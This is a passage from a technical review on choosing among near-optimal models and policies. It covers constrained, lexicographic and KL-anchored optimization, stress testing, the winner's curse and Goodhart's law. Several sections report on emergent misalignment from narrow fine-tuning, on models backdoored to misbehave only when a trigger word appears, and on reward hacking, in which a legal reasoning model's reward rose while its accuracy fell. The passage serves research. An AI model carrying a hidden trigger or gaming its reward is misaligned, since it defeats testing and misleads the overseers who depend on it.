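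The training examples seem to permit at least two generalizations. A model could learn to write insecure code or to behave harmfully in general. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. These models did not show similar broad misbehavior, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters. Because the requests differed, however, this experiment doesn't show that identical training data can lead to both outcomes.

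Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one open model on a fixed set of risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They looked for a run that fitted the advice as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. According to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they tried 29 learning-rate schedules and found no such run. In most of their wider experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

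This suggests that, as in CoinRun, training consistently favors one solution. But the search covered only one model and one dataset, and varied only the learning-rate schedule. There may be a narrow solution that fits well but that training would not reach under any such schedule.

Researchers disagree about why training favors the broad solution. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after fine-tuning a base model, which had no earlier safety training. However, they had to put their questions to it in a coding context, and some of its answers were hard to classify as either insecure code or broader misbehavior.

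*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* argues that harmful behavior spreads more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. Other findings fit this account. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for them in a code format. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions. The activity produced by a test question before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

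*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the evidence for each competing account comes from a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the accounts against one another. Meanwhile, developers cannot assume that a narrow change in training will have only narrow effects, including when they train chatbots to be warmer.

### How much the ordinary score predicts

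The primary metric predicts a good deal about behavior on unfamiliar data when models' scores clearly differ. In the image experiments, BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on the ordinary test and by 26 points on ObjectNet, far more than the variation between copies of either network. D'Amour and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that larger models trained on more data improve on many stress tests roughly in line with their ordinary accuracy.

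The score is much less informative when models are nearly tied. Even then, it correlated moderately with a few stress-test results, including BiT's on ObjectNet (0.47) and BERT's on misspelled text (about 0.4), but only weakly with most of BERT's other results. Models with equal scores may still behave alike in many ways because training has fixed those behaviors.

Chance can also make equivalent models look different. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 over the whole population the test set was drawn from. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger model, most of the variation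 was real, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 over the population.

Developers should therefore discount small differences between near-optimal models, particularly on small stress tests. But this kind of chance could not plausibly produce McCoy and colleagues' range of 0 to 66%. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also made different choices on the same sets of responses.

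### Choosing better behavior in a prostate cancer model

Developers can also choose deliberately among near-optimal models. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. An ordinary model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer, all else being equal, which contradicted what clinicians expected.

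The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumor stage, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then trained a second model that had to obey these rules. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that each ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor about 77% of the time. Across many training runs, the rules improved performance with only 100 or 200 training patients and made no visible difference with more. The two kinds of model still made somewhat different predictions even with thousands of training patients.

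When Vallon and colleagues reversed the clinicians' rules, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or tumor stage, performance got worse at every training size. Near-optimal models could satisfy the original rules but not the reversed ones.

The improvement was hard to recognize in individual cases. Six clinicians compared charts explaining the two models' predictions for 216 patients and preferred the constrained model only 47.7% of the time (confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2%). They were more likely to choose it when the explanations differed more. Part of the difficulty may be that a chart for one patient doesn't show how the prediction would change as the cancer advances.

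### What stress tests can settle

A stress test can show that a model lacks a property its users need, or help a developer choose among models that score equally on the primary metric. Both uses require someone to know what to test. CoinRun agents looked successful until researchers moved the coin, and a driving policy may do well only among copies of itself, so its results depend on which other drivers the test includes.

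Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests generally had little correlation in their language experiments. They recommend designing tests around the needs of each application. They also treat a result as applying only to the trained model that was tested, so a developer who retrains with a new seed should test again.

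Some behavior may appear only under conditions that a tester would be unlikely to try. Betley and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. A test without the trigger would not reveal the misalignment, however many questions it included.

Once developers use a stress test to choose a model, the test score becomes a secondary objective and is no longer an independent check. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this effect with reward models. The reward model used to select responses scored them higher than other reward models did. A new test can expose such overestimates, but it may miss errors it shares with the first test.

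## How is a secondary objective optimized inside the set?

A developer looking for the most human-like or least harmful policy in the near-optimal set usually can't list and compare all the members, so they have to build the tolerance into the search, or search more loosely and check the primary score afterwards. Some of the methods below guarantee a near-optimal result, while for others it depends on the settings the developer chooses.

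### Constrained optimization

The most direct method is to maximize the secondary objective while requiring a minimum score on the primary one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained Markov decision process as an ordinary one with several reward functions. One is the objective, and the others restrict which policies are allowed.

To search the near-optimal set this way, the developer first finds the best possible return, J₁*, ignoring the second objective. The next step is to choose the occupancy measure ρ, the policy's footprint of states and actions, that solves

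$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge 0}\quad & \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,R_2(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s,\\
& \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,R_1(s,a)\ \ge\ J_1^{*}-\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two rewards, d₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The flow constraints in the middle line allow only footprints that are possible in the environment. The last line keeps the policy within the tolerance.

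Both scores and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown shares ρ(s, a), so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The solution also gives the policy, because the probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent in the state.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes at the start of each trip. Route A has a return of 10 and a second score of 0, and route B has a return of 9 and a second score of 5. If the agent takes B on a share p of its trips, its average return is 10 − p and its average second score is 5p. At a tolerance of 0.5, p can be at most 0.5, so the best solution takes B half the time and scores 2.5. Other tolerances give these results:

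| Tolerance | Trips on route B | Return | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 9.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 100% | 9 | 5 |

The solution uses the whole tolerance until there is nothing more to gain.

This method guarantees that the resulting policy is in the set if the rewards and transition probabilities in the program are correct. But the guarantee covers only the average return. At a tolerance of 0.5, half of the trips have a return of 9, below the required 9.5.

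A developer who needs the same action every time would have to stay with route A at that tolerance. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) give a similar two-route example in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. They note that finding the best non-random policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, but that such a policy may still be useful when people need to interpret it.

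Linear programs also become slow when there are many states. On a simulated racetrack with 74,636 states, Miura and colleagues' program took 6 to 15 minutes, depending on the tolerances. A search that added states only as it needed them took about 26 seconds and found equally good policies. On another track, where the search had to examine about half the states, it saved almost no time except at the widest tolerances.

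### The shadow price

In the route example, each extra unit of tolerance raises the best second score by 5, up to a tolerance of 1. This rate is called the shadow price of the constraint, and linear programming software reports it with the solution. Above a tolerance of 1, the rate is zero because the agent already takes route B on every trip. In larger problems, the rate falls in steps as the tolerance widens, because the solution first uses the changes that raise the second score most per unit of tolerance.

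Knowing how much human-likeness improves for each point of return given up helps a developer decide how much tolerance to allow. If giving up another point would improve human-likeness only slightly, the developer can stop there. This rate does not include unmeasured harm.

Replacing the constraint with a weighted sum of the two scores can fail even when the developer knows the right weight. In the example, the sum is the second score plus 5 times the return. Route A gets 0 + 50 and route B gets 5 + 45, so they tie, and an ordinary solver may return either one. With a slightly larger weight on return, the solver always picks A. With a slightly smaller weight, it always picks B, which is outside the set at a tolerance of 0.5. No fixed weight singles out the even mixture. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy",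 a name taken from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

### Lexicographic optimization

A lexicographic order compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. This amounts to a tolerance of zero, which can still leave many policies to choose from.

In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) look for the fastest policy among those with the highest chance of reaching a goal. They delete every action that no optimal policy uses, then minimize the average number of steps with the actions that remain. Their example is Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice to reach a gem without falling into a hole. A standard tool called Storm found a policy with the highest possible chance of reaching the gem, but it took 345 steps on average.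 Other policies with the same chance of success took only 34.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added a tolerance, which they call slack. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and action, compute the best return the agent can get after taking that action.
2. In each state, remove the actions whose return falls more than η short of the best one.
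3. Maximize the second objective using only the remaining actions.

The allowance η applies to every decision, so the losses can add up. An agent that gives up η at every step loses, in total,

$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^{2}\eta+\cdots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the total loss can be 100 times the per-step allowance η, so a developer who wants to lose at most 1 overall can allow only 0.01 per step. If η is 1, the agent could lose as much as 100, which is the entire return of an agent that earns 1 at every step.

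If the model is correct, setting η = (1 − γ)ε guarantees that the policy's return is within ε of the best return from every state, so the policy meets the stricter definition of near-optimality.

The guarantee makes the method conservative, because it assumes the agent may use its full allowance at every step. In the route example, route B gives up 1 unit of return in a single decision. With a total tolerance of 1 and γ = 0.99, the allowance for each decision is only 0.01, so the method rejects route B. It returns route A with a second score of 0, while the linear program returns route B with a score of 5. Miura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that solutions from per-state allowances can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, such solutions also changed abruptly as the allowance grew, while solutions with a single overall tolerance changed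 more gradually.

Miura and colleagues apply each tolerance to the total from the start and solve one constrained problem for each objective in turn. With three objectives, widening the tolerance on the first can make the third worse. Their racing car first minimizes time, then changes in velocity, then visits to unsafe places. A wider tolerance on time may allow a smoother drive. The last stage must then keep the drive nearly that smooth, which can make unsafe places harder to avoid.

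### When the order of objectives changes

Wray and colleagues also let the order of the objectives depend on the situation. They planned routes on real street maps for a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, the planner minimizes travel time first, but allows up to 10 extra seconds to favor roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, reducing manual driving effort comes first. In a part of Boston, the resulting policy sent the car along a more direct route when the driver was alert and a longer, self-driven one when the driver was tired.

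Changing the order of objectives between contexts can create new problems where the contexts meet. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) computes a separate policy for each context, such as a highway or a construction zone, then combines them according to the context of each state. The combined policy may send a car in circles, even though each separate policy would have reached the destination. The algorithm looks for states from which the car can never arrive and recalculates the policies for lower-priority contexts until no such states remain. This ensures only that the car has some chance of arriving, so a developer who wants a near-optimal policy would still have to check the combined policy's return.

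*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines when a strict order of objectives is the right choice, and derives one from assumptions about preferences. The key assumption is that some outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny increase in its probability. A single reward number can't represent such preferences, but a pair of numbers compared in order can.

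Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, when objectives allow no trade-off, some non-random policy is optimal from every starting state. Constrained problems lack this property, and Miura and colleagues' example shows that a positive tolerance can make randomizing necessary. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. Their account would put safety first. A developer who instead treats safety as a secondary objective improves it only as far as the tolerance on the main task permits.

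### Using the tolerance to reduce side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) applies lexicographic optimization to harms that designers overlooked. In one example, a robot has to push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. Its model of the room doesn't include the rug, so it dirties the rug by pushing the box across it. The damage goes unmeasured until someone gives the robot feedback about it, and avoiding it can then become a secondary objective.

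The robot first collects feedback on which actions cause damage, either from a person or by exploring in a simulator. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on. Finally, it plans again, putting the original task first and using the tolerance to reduce the predicted penalty.

Saisubramanian and colleagues choose the tolerance by comparing the best plan with the best plan that uses no harmful actions. If the first takes 20 minutes and the second 22, the smallest tolerance that avoids all the damage is 2 minutes. If no harmless plan exists, the user has to set the tolerance. The method uses as much of the tolerance as it takes to reduce the damage, however small the reduction, so a user might lose a lot of time to prevent a little more dirt.

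The approach was tested in simulation on box pushing and on a driving task in which a fast car splashes pedestrians. When the damage was avoidable, the tolerance needed to avoid it was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. Widening the tolerance from 40% to 100% of that cost tended to reduce the damage and had little effect on performance on the main task.

The type of feedback made a large difference:

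- Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and names a better action, required the fewest examples but constant supervision.
- Approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions worked well after about 500 examples if the person rejected every harmful action. If the person rejected only severe harm, the robot didn't learn about mild harm.
- Demonstrations were easier to provide, but they did not always reduce the damage, partly because they gave no information about situations the person never entered.

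Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a weighted sum of task reward and damage. It performed poorly when the penalty was learned from limited feedback, but sometimes did about as well as an ideal planner when the damage was known perfectly. Errors in the learned penalty therefore caused at least part of the poor performance.

The approach works only if the robot can represent the harm. When the researchers removed the type of floor surface from the robot's description of its situation, the robot could no longer properly learn which pushes did damage. They also limited the method to harms that are undesirable but not dangerous, occur every time the robot takes certain actions, and appear immediately. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues extended it to several agents whose actions jointly cause harm, again within a set tolerance on their assigned tasks.

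### Pulling a policy toward an anchor

Training with an anchor penalty, as in Cornelisse and colleagues' driving study, maximizes

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,D(\pi),$$

where D(π) is the KL divergence between the anchor and the policy π, and the weight β determines how strongly training pulls the two together. Developers often prefer this method because it adds only one term to ordinary training and works with large neural networks. A later section discusses whether it makes policies better partners for people.

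By itself, the penalty does not guarantee any primary score, since neither the best return nor the tolerance appears in the formula. Suppose the anchor takes route B on 90% of its trips, and the divergence runs from the anchor to the new policy, as in the driving study. The best policy then depends on the weight:

| Weight β | Trips on route B | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.91 |
| 0.625 | 50% | 9.5 |
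| 2 | 83% | 9.17 |

Unlike the weighted sum of scores, the KL penalty can produce a mixture of routes, because it gets steeper as the policy moves away from the anchor. A weight of 0.625 lowers the return by exactly the tolerance of 0.5, but a weight of 2 puts the policy outside the set. The loss in return also depends on the task. If route B had a return of 5 instead of 9, the same weight of 2 would reduce the policy's return to about 8.3.

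A developer can correct this by measuring the finished policy's return and, if it is too low, retraining with a smaller penalty weight. The guarantee on return then comes from this check. Alternatively, the developer can add an explicit constraint on return and use the penalty only as the secondary objective.

A fixed penalty has the same weakness when it represents safety. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a planner that minimizes path length plus a penalty for time in a dangerous area. It cuts through part of the area to save distance, whereas a planner that puts safety strictly first goes around it.

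### Training many candidates and picking one

The simplest method is to train many policies as usual, for example with different seeds, keep those whose primary score is within the tolerance of the best, and pick the one that scores highest on the secondary objective. This works even when the secondary objective is hard to include in training, as with ratings from people who have used the finished system.

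The developer keeps candidates whose primary metric is within a set tolerance of the best candidate trained, which may itself fall short of the true optimum. If the best possible return is 100 and the best candidate reaches 98, a tolerance of 1 admits a policy with a return of 97, three points below the optimum. Measurement error can also admit a candidate that is outside the tolerance, so the developer should test the chosen policy again on new data. That policy's score on the secondary objective also tends to be an overestimate, and a later section explains why.

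The method can find only policies that training produces. If 5% of training runs give a near-optimal policy with the desired property, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. If training never produces such a policy, as seemed to happen with CoinRun, more runs won't help.

### Searching for different policies with DOMiNO

A developer can get more varied candidates by making variety an objective. DOMiNO, a method from Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind, trains several policies at once and maximizes the differences between them, while requiring each to achieve at least a fixed fraction α of the best return. With α = 0.9, the tolerance is 10% of the best return.

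DOMiNO compares policies by their occupancy, or how often they visit each state. In its main experiments, it summarizes each policy by the average body positions and velocities over the states visited. Each policy earns extra reward for moving its averages away from those of the most similar policy in the group. In one version, this reward falls to zero at a chosen distance, so the developer can specify how different the policies should be.

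One policy trains only for the ordinary reward, and its score is the estimate of the best return. Each of the other policies has its own Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the ordinary reward relative to the reward for being different. During training, the multiplier rises when the policy's return is below the required level and falls when it is above.

Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO on a simulated two-legged figure that had to stand. With α = 0.9, ten policies learned to stand in different ways, including on both legs, on either leg, with legs spread and while stamping. Lowering α allowed more variety. When they used fixed weights instead, small changes in the weights made the policies jump between high return with little variety and low return with great variety, much as the weighted sum jumps between routes A and B.

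DOMiNO's result is less certain than a linear program's because its estimate of the best return changes during training and its search for variety is not proven to succeed. In the experiments, however, the policies met the required return across different group sizes and values of α.

The researchers then used the varied policies for a form of train-and-pick. They changed the simulated body or its surroundings, for instance by disabling some of its joints at intervals, and ran each of the ten policies ten times. They picked the one that did best and measured it on 40 new runs, so that its final score didn't come from the runs used to choose it. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward when the changes were small, and often earned 1.5 to 2 times as much when they were larger.

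## Why can this increase a harm that nobody measures?

Choosing a policy by a secondary objective can make an unmeasured harm more common, even when the policy stays within the tolerance, for four main reasons. The tolerance may leave room for the harm. The policies that do best on the secondary objective may be the more harmful ones. Measurement errors may make the chosen policy look better than it is. Strong optimization may lead to unusual policies, for which earlier evidence no longer holds. Formulas and numbers below without a source are original derivations, not published results.

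### Room for rare disasters

The tolerance limits a harm only to the extent that the harm lowers the primary score. Suppose each unit of harm puts a policy at least c points below the best return. A policy with expected harm H then falls short by at least cH, and it belongs to the near-optimal set only if that shortfall is within ε:

$$cH\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad H\le\frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

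Return is an average, so rare disasters have little effect on it, and even a tolerance that sounds strict can allow them. Suppose the best return is 100, the tolerance is 1, and a crash lowers an episode's return by 100 points. A policy in the near-optimal set may then crash in 1 episode out of 100. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could have 1,000 crashes a day.

The limit is weaker for harms that lower the policy's score less. A car that forces a cyclist off the road may lose only the time it spends braking. If that lowers the score by 0.05 points, a tolerance of 1 point permits up to 20 such incidents per trip, which is no limit in practice. If an incident doesn't lower the score, staying inside the near-optimal set does not limit how often it happens.

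Risky behavior may also earn reward, and the tolerance limits only the net loss in return. Suppose the best return is 100, each crash reduces the return by 100, and a fast driving style earns 102 on average before crashes are subtracted. A fast policy that crashes in 3 out of 100 episodes has an average return of 102 − 3 = 99, so it is in the set at a tolerance of 1. Its crash rate is three times what the tolerance would allow if fast driving earned no extra reward.

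The formula gives the most harm that the set allows, and the secondary objective affects how close the chosen policy comes to that limit. Optimization tends to use the whole tolerance when doing so raises the secondary score, as in the two-route example. If careless driving looks more human and therefore scores higher, the chosen policy may use some of the tolerance by crashing more often.

### When the secondary objective favors harmful policies

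Suppose a developer trains M candidates that all pass on the primary metric and picks the one with the highest secondary score. Assume that harm and the secondary score follow a joint normal distribution across the candidates, with correlation ρ. Let μ be the average harm and σ its standard deviation. For each standard deviation that a candidate's secondary score lies above the average, its expected harm changes by ρσ. The expected harm of the chosen policy is therefore

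$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,m,$$

where m is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the result when the average harm is 2% of trips and its standard deviation is 1 percentage point.

| Candidates | m | Harm if ρ = 0.4 | Harm if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.3% | 0.7% |

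With a correlation of 0.4, picking the best of 100 candidates increases harm by 50%. A correlation of −0.4 could arise if human-like drivers also give cyclists more room, and the same procedure would then reduce harm by 50%. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates has a smaller effect than the one before. The normal distribution is only an approximation, because a harm rate can't be negative, and the approximation is least reliable for extreme candidates.

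The correlation that matters is the one inside the near-optimal set, which can differ from the correlation across all policies. Suppose human-likeness S and harm H are unrelated across all policies, but return rises with human-likeness, falls with harm and also depends on other skills E:

$$\text{return}=S-H+E.$$

If the three terms are independent normal variables with equal variance, human-likeness and harm have a correlation of 0.5 among policies with the same return. Harm lowers return, so a more harmful policy can reach the same return only by making up the loss elsewhere, for example by being more human-like. A developer who found no link between human-likeness and harm in a broad sample of policies could therefore be wrong to assume there is none among the near-optimal ones.

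### When errors make the winner look better

Developers usually measure a secondary objective with some error. For example, ratings of human-likeness depend on the rater, and simulated results vary from run to run. The candidate with the highest measured score therefore probably benefited from an error in its favor.

This effect is often called the winner's curse. In the closely related optimizer's curse, estimates for the chosen option are too high on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing that idea in 2006. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in online experiments at Meta. Companies launch the changes that did best in testing, so they tend to overestimate the benefits, particularly when the experiments were too small to detect those benefits reliably.

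Suppose the candidates' true secondary scores have variance a, and the measurement errors are independent of them with variance b. Measured scores then have variance a + b, and their covariance with the true scores is a. If both the scores and the errors are normal, the expected share of a measured gain that is real is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For example, suppose true human-likeness has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.04. The real share is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0016), or 36%. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will appear about 0.125 above average, but its expected true advantage is only 0.045. Averaging four independent measurements of each candidate would raise the real share to 69%.

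A developer can also correct the estimates with shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the average and pulls noisier ones more strongly. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a system that improves prompts by testing variants. In its deployment data, the noise had a larger standard deviation than the true effects, so less than half of a typical measured gain was real. The uncorrected total gain of 29.4% was therefore too high.

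Shrinkage can change which candidate comes first when some measurements are noisier than others, but not when all are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to choose the best option or to know how good the chosen one is.

Measurement errors unrelated to harm don't increase it. They weaken the selection, so in the example above both the real gain and any change in harm are 60% of what they would be with exact measurement. However, the developer sees a gain almost three times as large as the real one, and may accept a wider tolerance because of it.

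The danger is greater when rating errors favor harmful policies. Raters who watch short clips might mistake driving very close to a cyclist for natural confidence. Suppose harm is unrelated to true human-likeness but has a correlation of 0.5 with the rating error. Its correlation with the measured score is then 0.5 × 0.04/0.05 = 0.4, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises harm from 2% to 3%.

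### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

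Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy, or substitute measure, can fail to achieve the real goal:

- **Regressional:** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, as in the winner's curse. No imperfect proxy avoids this.
- **Extremal:** Selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
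- **Causal:** Acting on the proxy, or on something connected to it, changes its link to the goal. If a teacher changes students' grades, the grades no longer show what the students have learned.
- **Adversarial:** Other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a well-known story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The causal variant can also arise in chatbot training. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favor length. Training a chatbot to score well on that model then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its own models were unlikely to be powerful enough for the adversarial variant, but later ones might be.

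According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the variants tend to appear as optimization gets stronger, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The extremal variant may give no warning under weak optimization, so a developer who tests a secondary objective with a few candidates may see only good results.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of this. A language model gives one of three responses to a prompt:

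| Response | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is positively correlated with quality, because it correctly ranks the two common responses. But the worst response has the highest proxy score. If a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, these figures give the following expected quality:

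| Responses sampled | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

The developer usually gets the best response with four samples, but with 100, the rare bad response almost always appears and is selected. With 19 or more samples, selection gives worse results than taking a single response at random.

A similar problem occurs in larger systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is unreliable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a reward for surface features of legal writing. Over three early checkpoints, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. Accuracy eventually fell on all 16 legal tasks and reached zero on nine, largely because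 the model stopped giving answers in the required format.

A diagnostic score for the model's reliance on surface features also stopped being useful. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was close to 0.99 for almost every answer, and nearly all the answers were wrong.

A tolerance on accuracy would have excluded this legal model, but not one that stayed accurate and became worse in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

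### Why improvement can turn into decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested how often this reversal happens to agents. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated many small decision problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each one, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make a series of proxies. As they optimized each proxy more strongly, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

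The explanation uses occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid increases both rewards.

When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it follows the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may reduce the true reward. Each further face forces another turn. The true reward is more likely to decline when the angle between it and the proxy is wide, and after more optimization.

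The tolerance sets a minimum return, which is a linear limit on the footprint and so adds another flat face. Suppose a search increases human-likeness and reduces harm until it reaches this limit. After that, it can increase human-likeness only by moving along the limit, which may increase harm. Requiring the policy to stay near-optimal can therefore cause the search to increase harm.

Karwowski and colleagues also proposed stopping optimization early, once further changes to the policy add too little proxy reward. Early stopping prevented the decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The method also requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a developer who has not identified a harm will find hard to set.

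*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows theoretically that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent whose capabilities are limited enough can still improve on the present situation with a simple proxy.

### Why extreme errors matter

How far a developer can safely push a score depends on how common very large errors are. With normal scores and errors, the real share of a gain stays at a/(a + b) however high the measured score is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this result to errors that have covariance c with the true score. The real share is then, in the limit of strong selection,

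$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

They call the normal case "benign" when true scores vary more than the errors. In that case, the true score keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation between measured and true scores among the top candidates falls toward zero. When the errors vary more, the same formula can give a negative share. With a = 9, b = 16 and c = −10, the expected true score falls by 0.2 points for each point of measured gain.

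Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, can cause larger problems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal that always lies between 0 and 1, combined with heavy-tailed errors, so a measured score of 50 must come almost entirely from error. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal rises at first and then falls back to its level without selection.

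They draw a rough guide from this kind of case. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, a developer should select no fewer than about the top half of candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. However, these limits depend on how the goal and the errors are distributed. In another of their examples, the goal had a heavy tail too, and selection became harmful only at about the top one in 4 million. When the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, even very strict selection works well.

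In the bounded-goal case, the errors are independent of the goal, so extreme selection ends up no worse than a random choice. It can do worse than random when the errors are largest for the worst candidates. In an example analyzed by Majka and El-Mhamdi, increasingly strict selection drives the goal toward its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. How the errors depend on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy their tail is.

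El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose developers underestimated how quickly users become addicted to its recommendations. Across 100,000 versions of the system, predicted and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest predicted score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this only as an illustration of the risk.

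The method of optimization also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite earlier work showing that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy with a very high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Such a policy can give slightly more probability to responses with enormous, mistaken rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n sampled responses avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, though not for those with the heaviest tails, such as power laws.

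### Is a random choice safer?

If choosing the best-scoring candidate can amplify harm, a developer might prefer to choose at random. In hiring and lending, many companies may use the same model, and anyone it wrongly rejects then loses every opportunity at once. One proposal is to use a random classifier ensemble, which keeps several models that perform well enough and draws one at random for each decision.

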